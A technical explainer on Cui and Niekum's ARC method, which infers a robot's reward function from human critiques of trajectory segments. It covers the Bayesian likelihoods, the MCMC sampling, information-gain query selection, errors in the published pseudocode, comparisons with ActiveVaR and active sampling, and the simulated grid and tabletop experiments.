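# Cui and Niekum's active reward learning from critiques

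## How a robot infers a reward from good and bad segments

Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC) is an algorithm for teaching a robot what a person wants. The robot shows the person a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and the actions the robot takes in them. The person marks which segments are good and which are bad, and the robot uses those marks to infer a reward function, a rule that gives each state a number for how desirable it is. Yuchen Cui and Scott Niekum presented the method in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* at the 2018 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), when Cui was Niekum's doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin. In a later research statement, *Interactive Robot Learning from Non-Expert Teachers* (2023), Cui wrote that she aims to develop robots that people without expertise can teach with little effort.

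The usual way to teach a robot without programming it is to demonstrate the task. Demonstrations take time, and people find it hard to tell which ones a robot would learn most from. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the risky moments in which a robot most needs to behave reliably may be rare in the demonstrations people naturally produce.

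An action query avoids this problem because the robot selects a state and asks the person to say or show the right action in it. But the person sees that state without context. Someone who can drive well in a simulator without much thought may still not know what to do when shown a single frozen frame. A critique keeps the context, and the person only has to recognise good behaviour without having to produce it, as Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) note in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The person can also be somewhere else, and Cui and Niekum imagine a deployed robot that contacts a remote call centre when it runs into an error.

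### From behaviour back to reward

ARC works in a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decision making. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, the value in Cui and Niekum's grid experiments, a reward of 1 three steps away is worth about 0.86 now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. When ARC infers a reward, it always uses the optimal policy for the reward function the robot is considering. An action is optimal in a state if no other action there has a higher Q-value, so a state can have several optimal actions.

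Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas planning computes a policy from a given reward function. The robot in ARC knows the whole decision process except the reward.

A robot cannot determine the reward from behaviour alone. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as does adding the same constant to every state's reward in a task that runs indefinitely. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial identifiability, and note that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had already acknowledged it in 2000, in the paper that formally introduced IRL. Brown and colleagues describe a more everyday ambiguity, in which a person puts a vase in the middle of a table once.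 The vase might belong in the middle, anywhere on the table, or above the cup.

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (BIRL) proposed that the robot keep a probability distribution over reward functions, called its belief, instead of settling on a single reward. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a reward proportional to its old probability times the likelihood of the evidence if that reward were the true one. The result therefore depends on how the likelihood is defined. Ramachandran and Amir defined one for demonstrations, and Cui and Niekum's contribution to the inference was to extend it to actions that a person has called bad.

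### One round of ARC

The robot begins each round by selecting the trajectory for which it expects the person's critique to most change its belief about the reward. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup across a room to a table, and its owner wants it to keep off the rug. Of its eight actions, the first three cross bare floor, the fourth takes it onto the rug, the fifth takes it further across, the sixth takes it off, and the last two bring it to the table.

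The owner puts a segmentation point wherever the verdict changes, here after the third and fifth actions, and labels the segments good, bad and good. ARC then gives each action the label of its segment, so the two points produce eight labelled state-action pairs, six good and two bad. The robot adds these to the pairs from earlier rounds, recomputes its belief from all the pairs, and generates the next trajectory. BIRL suits this approach because it treats each state-action pair as separate evidence. Methods that match feature counts, meaning how often a trajectory visits each kind of state, need complete trajectories and could not learn from a segment.

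The sixth action is labeled good even though the robot was on the rug, where its owner did not want it to be, when it took that action. Cui and Niekum assume that the teacher has been told to label optimal actions good and sub-optimal actions bad, and whether an action is optimal depends on the robot's current state. From the middle of the rug, the best action is to leave. A teacher who marks the whole detour as bad, including the recovery, gives the robot evidence that leaving the rug was a mistake.

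This definition is stricter than the wording Brown and colleagues use for the same query, "desirable and undesirable segments", because plenty of behaviour is desirable without being optimal. Most people would accept a slightly roundabout route that harms nothing, but under the definition at least one of its steps is bad. To apply the definition, the teacher has to know what else the robot could have done at each step. Cui and Niekum used a simulated teacher that could consult the true optimal policy, and left a study with human teachers to future work.

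### The probability of a label

For a state s, an action a and a candidate reward R, ARC's likelihoods are:

P(good | s, a, R) = exp(α·Q(s, a)) / Z

P(bad | s, a, R) = 1 − exp(α·Q(s, a)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(α·Q) over all actions available in s. The likelihood of a whole critique is the product of the likelihoods of its labelled pairs.

The expression for a good label is Ramachandran and Amir's model of a demonstrator, who picks actions at random with probabilities that grow exponentially with their Q-values. The confidence factor α sets how strongly the demonstrator favours actions with high Q-values. At α = 0, every action is equally likely and a label carries no information. As α grows, the probability concentrates on the best action. Bajgar and colleagues call the same parameter β and, as is usual, assume its value is known. Cui and Niekum set it by hand, but mention that an implementer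 could estimate it from data.

Take a state with four actions, A to D, whose Q-values under some reward are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Action | Q-value | Good label, α = 10 | Bad label, α = 10 | Good label, α = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | almost 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| C | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| D | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

Action B is only a tenth of a point worse than A, the best action. At α = 10, the likelihood that a teacher mistakenly labels B good is about one in four. At α = 200, it is about two in a billion, so a single such label is enough to make the robot all but rule out the correct reward, unless the other candidate rewards fit the label just as badly. Cui and Niekum used 200 in their main experiments because their simulated teacher made no mistakes, and they lowered it when they added noise to the labels.

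The effect of α depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value, which has exactly the same effect as doubling α, so keeping α = 200 in a task with rewards ten times larger is equivalent to raising it to 2,000. The model also assumes that teachers confuse actions of similar value and seldom confuse a good one with a terrible one. A teacher who puts a segmentation point one step late makes a different kind of mistake, and the mislabelled action may well be the worst in the trajectory. Even at α = 10, the model gives a good label on C a probability of only one in two hundred. Skalse and Abate warn more generally that IRL algorithms rest on simple models of human behaviour, that real people depart from these models, and that the inferred reward can be wrong as a result.

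### From labels to a belief

Suppose the robot is considering just two reward functions, R1 and R2, and thinks them equally likely. Under R1 a certain action has probability 0.9 of getting a good label, under R2 only 0.2. If the person labels it good, the belief in R1 becomes

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82.

If the person labels it bad, the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.8, and the belief in R1 falls to 0.11. This is a slightly larger change than a good label would have caused, which is why it helps to let people label bad segments as well as good ones.

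Now suppose the action is one of three in a segment labelled good, each with the same pair of probabilities. The likelihoods multiply to 0.729 and 0.008, and the belief in R1 rises to 0.99. Multiplying lets the robot learn a lot from one label, but it also carries a risk. Ramachandran and Amir justified it for a demonstrator who follows a fixed policy and makes a new choice at every step. A teacher who labels a segment has made only one judgement, perhaps a hasty one, but the formula counts it three times.

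The robot cannot list every reward function when the number of states is realistic, so ARC approximates the belief with samples. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample more probable possibilities more often. The sampler starts from a random reward. At each step it changes the current reward slightly, solves the decision process for the new reward to get its Q-values, and compares the posterior probabilities of the two rewards. It always accepts the new reward if that reward is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. Cui and Niekum keep only every twentieth sample because consecutive samples are very similar.

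Cui and Niekum's published pseudocode needs a correction here. It adds a reward to the list only when the sampler accepts a move, whereas the standard method also records the current reward again after every rejection. The list needs these repeats to reflect the probabilities. If the only rewards were R1 and R2, with probabilities 0.82 and 0.18, and the sampler always proposed the other one, a list of accepted moves would alternate between them. Each would then get an estimated probability of one half.

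Z depends on the reward, so it does not cancel when the sampler compares two rewards. Without Z, adding 0.1 to the reward of every state would raise every Q-value by 2 (at γ = 0.95) and, at α = 10, multiply the likelihood of each good label by almost 500 million, although the optimal policy would be the same. Ramachandran and Amir, as well as Cui and Niekum, also print a compact form of the posterior for demonstrations, in which a single constant absorbs all the normalising terms. Brown and colleagues write out the sum over actions in full, so their version is safer to code from.

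With γ = 0.95 and rewards of up to 1, Q-values can reach 20. At α = 200, this means computing the exponential of 4,000, which overflows ordinary floating-point numbers. Subtracting the largest Q-value in the state from all of them before exponentiating avoids the overflow and leaves the ratio unchanged. For bad labels, adding up the probabilities of the other actions is better than subtracting the labeled action's probability from 1, because the subtraction can round to zero and give zero probability to a reward that is only very unlikely.

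### Tied actions

Cui and Niekum say that a state can have more than one optimal action, and they define a good label as a statement that the action belongs to the optimal set. Their formula does not quite match that definition. The terms exp(α·Q)/Z add up to 1 over the actions in a state, which is correct for the probabilities that a demonstrator will take each action. The probabilities that each action is optimal should instead add up to the expected number of optimal actions, which can be anywhere from one to the total number of actions. The paper does not discuss this discrepancy, but its effects are easy to calculate.

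Two actions can easily tie for best. On an open grid with the goal up and to the right, for example, moving up and moving right are equally good. Each tied action gets a probability of at most 0.5, however large α is. At high α, the model therefore treats good and bad labels on either action as about equally likely. Under a rival reward that makes only one of the two actions best, a good label on that action has a likelihood close to 1. Each such label favours the rival by about two to one, even though both rewards agree completely with the teacher, and eight of them make the odds about 256 to one. A single good label on the other tied action would reverse this at high α, but the robot has to encounter that action first.

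The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere. All its Q-values are equal, so with four actions every good label has a likelihood of 1/4 and every bad label 3/4. But by the paper's definition, a zero reward makes every action optimal, so one bad label should nearly rule it out. Relative to a reward that predicts every label correctly, the zero reward becomes a hundred times less likely after four good labels, but only after about sixteen bad ones. At lower α, a correct bad label can even be more likely under the zero reward than under the correct reward. In the table above, such a label on B has a likelihood of 0.73 at α = 10, slightly less than the 0.75 it has under the zero reward.

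Models of choice have a well-known related difficulty. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who can pass an obstacle on the left or the right by equally good routes. The exponential model gives each side a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right, almost identical to the first, lowers the probability of going left to 0.25. In the paper's online study, the share of people who chose left was 0.41, while the model predicted 0.23. Ties have also misled methods for choosing queries. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that looks for states where the demonstrator's action is hard to predict. The test grid had a "jail" cell from which no action leads out. All actions there are equally good, so the demonstrator's choice cannot be predicted, and the method requested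 demonstrations only from the jail.

Anyone implementing ARC first needs to know how common ties are in the task. Where rewards vary continuously from state to state, exact ties will be rare and the published formula should do little harm. Where many states share the same reward, as on a mostly bare floor, a likelihood that compares each action with the best one is closer to what the teacher is asked to judge. One candidate is exp(α·(Q(s, a) − max Q)), which equals 1 for every optimal action, tied or not. Without a small allowance for error, say 5 per cent, a single mistaken bad label on an optimal action would give the true reward zero probability. Another drawback is that only bad labels still count against the zero reward. Fixing the overall size of the reward's weights, as Brown and colleagues did for the true rewards in their grid experiments, excludes all-zero weights and gives α a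 stable scale. Cui and Niekum's experiments cover only the original formula, so anyone who makes these changes should test them on simulated critiques first.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a different likelihood, based on treating many kinds of human feedback as a choice among options. It models a person who rewards or punishes a robot as comparing what the robot did with what they expected it to do. This can be applied to single actions by using the plain average of the four Q-values as the expectation and keeping the factor of 10. If two actions tie for best at 1.0 and the others are at 0.5, each of the tied actions then has a 92 per cent chance of a good label. Under a zero reward, good and bad labels are equally likely. But B in the earlier table has an 85 per cent chance of a good label, even though ARC's instructions require a bad one. The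 model therefore suits a teacher who approves whatever looks better than expected, but not one who has been told to accept only the best.

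## Choosing which trajectory to show

The likelihood gives the probability of a good or bad label under any candidate reward, so the robot can also use it to predict a critique before asking for one. ARC predicts the labels for each trajectory in a candidate set and shows the person the trajectory whose labels are expected to change the robot's belief about the reward most. The calculation starts with single actions.

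### What one label is worth

Cui and Niekum measure a change of belief by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new belief P and an old belief Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(R) · ln(P(R) / Q(R)),

summed over the rewards R. If a label leaves the belief unchanged, the divergence is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

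The robot does not know which label it will get. It therefore works out the divergence for both and weights each by the probability of that label:

G = P(good) · D(belief after good ‖ belief now) + P(bad) · D(belief after bad ‖ belief now).

This is the expected information gain. P(good) is the average likelihood of a good label over the rewards, weighted by the current belief.

In the earlier example, two rewards were equally likely. R1 gave an action a 0.9 chance of a good label and the other reward gave it a 0.2 chance, so the robot predicts a good label with probability 0.55. A good label would raise the belief in R1 to 0.82, a divergence of 0.219 nats from the current belief. A bad label would lower it to 0.11, a divergence of 0.344 nats. The expected gain is 0.55 × 0.219 + 0.45 × 0.344 = 0.275 nats, about 40 per cent of the gain needed to be certain which reward is correct. If both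 rewards gave the action the same chance of a good label, neither label would change the belief and the expected gain would be zero.

The expected information gain from a single good-or-bad label is at most 0.693 nats, however many rewards the robot is considering, because an answer with two options can't carry more information than that. An implementer can easily test the code by checking that no computed gain exceeds this limit.

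### From one action to a whole trajectory

With A actions per state, there are A^N action sequences of length N. Four actions and eight steps give 65,536, so ARC cannot score them all. Adding the action with the highest gain at each step is much faster, but the resulting trajectory may go back and forth between two cells, which a person would struggle to judge. Cui and Niekum instead draw rewards from the current belief, compute the optimal policy for each, and follow that policy to produce a candidate. The actions in each candidate then serve one consistent aim, which makes it easier to read.

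This also limits what the robot can ask about, because every candidate is the best behaviour under some reward that the robot still finds plausible. If none of the sampled rewards favours driving across the rug, the robot never shows that behaviour, so the person cannot label it.

To score a candidate exactly, the robot would have to consider every possible set of labels, 256 of them for eight actions. ARC follows only one. It computes the gain for the first action, assumes that the person gives the more likely label, updates the belief accordingly, and computes the gain for the second action from there. The score is

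G(trajectory) = Σ βⁱ · G(sᵢ, aᵢ), with β = 0.9.

The discount β favours trajectories that are informative early on, because later gains depend on more assumed labels. If the first action has a weight of 1, the eighth has a weight of 0.48.

Suppose a candidate has three actions, each with the same 0.9 and 0.2 chances of a good label as before. The gains fall from 0.275 to 0.179 to 0.059 nats because each assumed label leaves less to learn. Without the discount they add up to 0.513, close to the 0.517 from a full calculation over all possible labels. The discount lowers the score to 0.484.

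A high-scoring trajectory can still be tedious to critique if its labels keep changing, so Cui and Niekum suggest subtracting a penalty from the score each time the expected label differs from the previous one.

### A small illustration

Cui and Niekum illustrate the gain calculation on a 5×5 grid where each cell has one of five features. The robot starts with two demonstrations and then asks about one action at a time, choosing the one with the highest expected gain. Entropy measures how spread out the belief is, and policy loss is how much less reward the learned policy gets than the optimal one.

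| Iteration | Expected gain | Entropy | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | 4.28 | 231.58 | 32% |
| 2 | 4.26 | 159.88 | 28% |
| 3 | 4.96 | 151.70 | 24% |
| 4 | 5.29 | 150.42 | 0% |

The selected actions tended to explore cells with different rewards, as one would hope. But this was one run on one grid, with no comparison to random queries, so it shows only that the calculation can pick sensible queries.

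The gains in the table cannot be correct. A good-or-bad label can provide at most 0.693 nats, and every gain listed is at least six times that. Even learning which of four actions was best could provide at most 1.39 nats. ARC only needs to rank its candidates, so the wrong scale would not necessarily lead to bad queries, but it suggests that the program computed something other than the expected gain as defined.

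### Coding from the published pseudocode

Cui and Niekum's own program may differ from their pseudocode, but someone who codes from the paper will run into several inconsistencies.

Algorithm 1 is the sampler that approximates the belief. It stores only accepted rewards, and after accepting a move it replaces the current reward but not its policy. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, which Cui and Niekum adapted, replaces both. Algorithm 1 also keeps the random reward it starts from, although the early part of a chain is usually discarded.

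The paper then gives two incompatible ways of computing the divergence. The text uses distances between samples:

D ≈ (d/n) Σ ln(νᵢ/ρᵢ) + ln(m/(n − 1)).

Here d is the number of reward parameters, and n and m are the numbers of samples from the new and old beliefs. For each new sample, ρ is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new samples, and ν is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the old ones. The estimate is large when the new samples lie close together and far from the old ones. However, the correction to the sampler puts repeated rewards in the list, so ρ can be zero, and the formula then divides by zero.

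Algorithm 2 computes the gain without using distances. It pools the rewards from three chains, one for the current belief and one for each possible label. It then calculates the probability of every pooled reward under each of the three beliefs and applies the KL formula directly. Missing repeats do little harm here because the algorithm recalculates the probabilities. But the chains already visit probable regions more often, so when rewards are continuous, weighting the visited rewards by their probability counts that probability twice.

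The last inconsistency is in the label probabilities. The paper's equations 16 and 17 compute each label's probability from the current belief, as the definition requires, but Algorithm 2 computes it from the belief that already includes that label. In the two-reward example, with no earlier labels, Algorithm 2 gives the two labels weights of 0.425 and 0.325 instead of 0.55 and 0.45, and the gain is 0.205. The pseudocode adds up these weights before it normalises the beliefs, so they also shrink with each earlier label.

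Normalising the beliefs first makes the result worse. The weights become 0.77 and 0.72, and the gain 0.42. Suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure of R1, and an action has a 0.999 chance of a good label under R1 and 0.001 under R2. The correct gain is 0.05 nats. Normalising first gives 3.5, because the robot weights the bad label as if it were already convinced of R2. Cui and Niekum introduced the weights to stop unlikely labels from dominating in this way. An error of this kind could produce gains as large as those in the 5×5 illustration, although noise in the distance-based estimate could too. The remedy is to predict labels from the current belief and check that the two probabilities add up to 1.

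### The cost of a query

For each action in each candidate trajectory, ARC runs two sampling chains, one per label, and solves a decision process at every step of each chain. Cui and Niekum's chains converged within 12,000 steps on an 8×8 grid. With chains of that length, comparing ten candidates of eight actions each would take 160 chains and 1.92 million solved decision processes for a single query. The real number would be higher, because Algorithm 1 counts only accepted moves towards a chain's length.

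Ramachandran and Amir's original sampler avoids some of this work. For a fixed policy, Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so checking whether the old policy is still optimal after a small change takes little computation. Their sampler solves for a new policy only if the old one is no longer optimal, and it starts from the old one because the two are usually similar. Their proof that the chain converges in polynomial time is less helpful, because its bound grows exponentially with α/(1 − γ), which is 4,000 at Cui and Niekum's settings. An implementer should start several chains from different random rewards and check that they agree.

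Cui and Niekum acknowledge that the amount of computation is a practical concern. Brown and colleagues, a team that included both of them, timed ARC on 8×8 grids with 48 features. Each iteration took 865.7 seconds, so a person giving fifteen critiques would wait more than three and a half hours.

### Asking where the policy is at risk

Brown and colleagues' alternative, ActiveVaR, finds states where the robot's current policy might do badly. VaR stands for value at risk, a finance term for a loss exceeded only with some small probability. The robot samples rewards once, takes the most probable one, and computes the optimal policy for it. For every state and every sampled reward, it calculates how much that policy would lose compared with the optimal policy for the sampled reward. The 95th percentile of these losses is the state's risk. The robot starts in the riskiest state, follows its current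 policy for a fixed number of steps, and asks for a critique of that trajectory.

Suppose that in one state the policy loses nothing under 90 of 100 sampled rewards and 5 points under the other ten, while in another state it loses 1 point under all 100. ActiveVaR starts from the first state because its 95th percentile loss is 5 points, compared with 1 in the second, even though its average loss is only 0.5 points, compared with 1 in the second.

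ActiveVaR took 0.0101 seconds per iteration, and a random choice of starting state took 0.0015. ARC still learned more per query. Brown and colleagues put the time saving at "three orders of magnitude" in their conclusion, but their timings imply a factor of about 86,000, nearly five orders. The short times may cover only the choice of query, since all three methods also have to sample rewards after each critique, and 0.0015 seconds seems too short for that. If the sampling took about a second, the saving over a whole round would be close to a thousandfold.

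Brown and colleagues add that ARC's inference cannot run in parallel. This is true within a chain and along a trajectory, where each step depends on the label assumed before it. But the candidates do not depend on one another, so ten processors could score ten at once, though the wait would still be over a minute.

On the 8×8 grids, ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random queries. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the dense rewards, which made almost any trajectory informative. ActiveVaR's advantage was much larger in a grid with sparse rewards and few informative starting states. In a similar grid with a barrier, random queries needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

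ActiveVaR also gives the robot a rule for when to stop asking, which ARC does not. The robot stops once the risk in every state is below a chosen threshold. To make the threshold easier to choose, Brown and colleagues divide the loss by the optimal value, so that a threshold of 5 per cent means the policy very probably achieves at least 95 per cent of what is possible. However, adding a constant to every reward changes the optimal value but not the behaviour, so the same policy can pass or fail depending on where zero falls on the reward scale. The rule also relies on the robot's belief being sound, so a robot that places too much trust in mistaken labels will stop too early.

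Brown and colleagues criticise ARC as "purely exploratory" because it is designed to learn about the reward without measuring how well its current policy performs. This is only partly fair, because at α = 200 a label depends almost entirely on which action is best. Two rewards that clearly favour the same action in every state therefore predict nearly the same labels, and ARC assigns little value to distinguishing them. However, ARC does not account for how much reward a mistake loses. It can assign the same value to resolving a disagreement over the best action whether the wrong choice loses a tenth of a point or ten points.

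ActiveVaR can choose a less useful question, as Bajgar and colleagues show with a two-step task. In the first state, one action earns 2 points and the other loses 2. Both lead to a second state, where one action earns 10 and the other loses 10. The robot does not know which is which. When γ is above 0.8, the risk is higher in the first state because it includes the possible losses from both steps, so ActiveVaR queries the first action. At γ = 0.95, the answer reduces the expected loss, averaged over the two starting states, from 10.75 to 9.75. Asking about the second action would have reduced it to 1. The example applies to questions about single actions. In the critique version, a trajectory from the first state continues into the second, and the person labels both actions. Bajgar and colleagues still consider ActiveVaR a strong option, and it roughly matched their own methods on their 8×8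 grids.

### Information gain without the extra chains

Later work avoids running a new chain for every possible answer. In their workshop paper on whole trajectories, Bajgar and colleagues use an equivalent form of the expected gain. They sample a set of rewards from the current belief and simulate the expert's answer under each. They then divide each answer's probability under the reward that produced it by its average probability over all the sampled rewards. The expected gain is the average logarithm of this ratio. In the two-reward example, the log ratio for a good label under R1 is ln(0.9/0.55) = 0.49. Averaging over both rewards and both labels gives 0.275 nats again, without computing any new belief.

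On small grids, this calculation took about 6 seconds per query, plus about 20 for sampling the rewards. Sampling was now the slower part, though the comparison with the ARC timing is rough because the tasks and probably the hardware differed. Bajgar and colleagues also tried concentrating the simulations on the most promising starting states, and the simple method needed about twice the budget to match the result.

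Bajgar and colleagues' queries ask for demonstrations, but the formula requires only the probability of each answer under each reward, which ARC's likelihood gives for critiques. An implementer could therefore score all of ARC's candidates from a single chain per round. An estimate from N sampled rewards cannot exceed ln N. The limit is 3.0 nats with the 20 samples that Bajgar and colleagues used, while eight labels could in principle provide 5.5 nats.

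Running the chain also takes less computation now. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced ValueWalk, which samples Q-values instead of rewards. Computing rewards from Q-values takes one simple calculation, while computing Q-values from rewards requires solving the decision process. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) replaced the chain with a neural network that represents a distribution over Q-values. They used this distribution to choose where demonstrations should start in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states. Choosing by information gain and by ActiveVaR's rule both clearly beat random choice. They judge that methods based on Markov chains do not scale to such environments, which would rule out ARC as published.

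### What the guarantees cover

ARC has no guarantee that its queries will eventually produce a good policy. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) give one for a related method, PAC-EIG. The aim is a policy that is "probably approximately correct", meaning that its loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For each state, the method tracks whether the current policy's action is correct, nearly correct or wrong relative to each alternative. It chooses the query most informative about these classifications rather than about the reward.

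The proof has three steps. As long as no policy meets the target, there must be a state in which the robot may well be making a costly mistake. Observing the expert in that state yields at least a certain minimum of information. Since the robot's initial uncertainty is finite, it must reach the target after a limited number of queries. With S states and A actions, the minimum is

δ(1 − e^(−α(1−γ)ε))² / (4A²(A − 1)³S).

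For an 8×8 grid with four actions, γ = 0.95, α = 200 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats, and the bound on the expected number of queries is over two billion. The theorem guarantees that learning will not stall, but its bound is too loose to help plan a teaching session. The method was far faster in a test on a 10×10 grid with two starting states, where a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the same ε and δ within 50 queries. The proof assumes a finite number of states, a known α, and an expert who chooses actions by the exponential model. It covers only demonstrations, so a critique version would need a new proof.

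Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a faster rate when the robot instead chooses the environment in which the expert demonstrates. It might choose one with more friction, for example, so that the learned reward also works elsewhere. After n rounds, the loss across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. Their method begins by cycling through the environments, because the early reward estimate is too poor to show which one would be most informative. ARC has the same weakness, since it predicts labels from its current belief even when that belief rests on little evidence. Without demonstrations, it picks its first query at random but relies on its predictions from the second onwards. Showing a few more random trajectories at the start would be an easy precaution, and tests with a simulated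 teacher could show how many are worth the person's time.

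## What the simulated experiments found

Cui and Niekum tested ARC in two simulated tasks. A simulated teacher labelled every trajectory using the true optimal policy, making mistakes only in the noise tests. The paper's first figure shows a Toyota Human Support Robot presenting a trajectory to a person, but this is only an illustration, and the tests used no physical robot.

### The two tasks

The first task is to navigate an 8×8 grid. Each cell has a random set of binary features, and its reward is the sum of those features' weights, which are also random. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and every move succeeds. Cui and Niekum used 8, 16, 32 or 48 features and ran 100 experiments at each size. More features make the task harder, because the robot has more weights to learn and can infer less about other cells from any one cell.

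The second task is to place an object on a table that already holds two others. The states are possible positions of the robot's hand, and 32 binary features describe where each position lies relative to the two objects, for example one step to the left of object A. From each position the robot can move in eight directions or stay still. Cui and Niekum defined four true rewards and ran 100 experiments with each. They designed one so that several states have more than one optimal action.

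In the grid experiments, the features always accounted for the whole reward. A real person may care about something the features leave out, and these experiments can't show how well ARC works in that case.

### The baselines and the prediction

Cui and Niekum compared ARC with two other methods. In Random, the person also critiques trajectories, but these are chosen at random. In active sampling (AS), from Lopes, Melo and Montesano's *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2009), the person demonstrates the right action in the state where the robot is least sure of it.

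To find that state, AS samples rewards from the belief and computes the optimal policy for each. Suppose it has ten samples. In one state, all ten policies go up, so the entropy is zero. In another, five go up and five go right, so "up" and "right" each have a 50% chance of being correct and an entropy of 0.693 nats. The other two actions have zero entropy. The average over the four actions is 0.347, so AS queries the second state.

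AS does not produce trajectories, so in each round Cui and Niekum had it select as many states as a trajectory had actions. With queries of length eight, the robot received eight demonstrations under AS or eight labels under ARC. Choosing eight states at once probably makes AS less efficient per demonstration, because several of the states may depend on the same unknown weight. But Lopes and colleagues also used batches, of ten states in one experiment and two in another.

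Cui and Niekum expected AS to do better than ARC in the early rounds. Most states have more bad actions than good ones, so learning which action is right usually gives the robot more information than learning that one action is wrong. They predicted that ARC would beat Random in each round and catch up with AS once ARC's belief was accurate enough to predict labels well. If marking a segmentation point took as much effort as giving a demonstration, they expected ARC to beat AS for the same labelling effort.

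### Policy loss in the grids

The results matched the prediction. After four rounds, ARC's average policy loss was about midway between those of AS and Random. After twelve, it was very close to AS's, and lower in the grids with fewer features. With 48 features, ARC beat Random by a large margin and slowly caught up with AS. Cui and Niekum give most of these results as graphs, without the underlying numbers.

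The near tie after twelve rounds is weaker evidence than it looks because the grid has only 64 states. AS had received 96 demonstrations by then and could have queried every state by the eighth round, so ARC may have caught up partly because AS had little left to learn. In a task with thousands of states, AS could keep its early lead for much longer.

That early lead may also have come more from the demonstrations themselves than from how AS chose them. In Lopes and colleagues' tests, AS needed about a third as many samples as random selection when only the goal's position was unknown. It had no apparent advantage when every cell had its own independent reward, because an answer about one state gave too little information about the others. A grid with 48 weights for 64 cells is closer to the second case. Demonstrations in randomly chosen states would have been a useful third baseline.

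ARC's lead over Random could come from its sensible candidate trajectories or from picking the most informative of them. Cui and Niekum do not describe how Random generated its trajectories. If Random chose its movements at random, ARC's use of sensible policies might account for part of the difference. In a later experiment by Brown and colleagues, their version of Random followed the robot's current best policy and still learned less per query than ARC, which makes sensible policies less likely to be the whole explanation.

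### How much effort a critique takes

In the grids, a trajectory of eight actions needed two segmentation points on average. Cui and Niekum counted each segmentation point as one unit of effort and each demonstration as one unit, or a tenth of a unit if the person had already given the same answer. By this measure, ARC clearly outperformed the other two methods in the 48-feature grids.

The comparison covers very different amounts of data. When the graph ends at 19 units, AS has completed two rounds and started a third, while ARC, at two units per query, has completed nine queries and collected 72 labels. The result therefore depends heavily on how much effort a segmentation point is assumed to take. The table shows how many critiques a person could give with the effort of 32 demonstrations, or four rounds of AS.

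| Effort of marking one point, in demonstrations | Effort of one critique | Critiques for the effort of 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |

If a point takes four times as much effort as a demonstration, each method gets four rounds, and AS was ahead after four rounds. The ratio at which the two methods do equally well for the same effort must therefore be lower than four. If ARC needed six rounds to match four rounds of AS, for example, that ratio would be about 2.7. Cui and Niekum argue that demonstrations can be the harder task when the person sees a state out of context. If so, ARC's advantage grows. If a point takes half as much effort as a demonstration, the person could give 32 critiques.

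The measure also leaves out the effort of watching. A trajectory that is good from start to finish has no segmentation points, but the person has to watch all of it to know that. If watching and judging eight actions takes as much effort as six demonstrations, a critique with two points takes eight units of effort, even when each point counts as only one. It is also unclear whether the measure includes labelling the segments. The labels must alternate, so the person only has to label the first segment, and one extra unit per trajectory would be reasonable. That would reduce the 16 critiques in the table to ten.

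### Placing an object

On the table task, ARC did better than predicted. After five rounds, it had lower policy loss and lower entropy over rewards than both AS and Random. This is surprising because the robot has nine actions to choose from, and by Cui and Niekum's own argument, a demonstration that singles out one action in nine should be even more useful than a demonstration in the grids.

Cui and Niekum give two reasons for ARC's lead. First, the task is small, so ARC needs only a few labels to predict further labels fairly accurately. Second, under the reward with tied actions, a demonstration shows only one of the optimal actions, while ARC can show the others and have them labelled good. They say that this is also why the entropy for AS rose after seven rounds. They averaged over all four rewards, so the results don't show how much of ARC's lead came from the one with ties. ARC's advantage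 will probably be smaller on tasks with few ties.

After the random first query, the second and third trajectories ARC chose were mostly in areas with high rewards. Cui and Niekum suggest that this helps the robot learn quickly which features matter most. However, ARC's candidates all tend to head for places where the robot already expects high rewards, so the pattern would probably appear to some extent even if ARC picked among them at random.

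### Wrong labels

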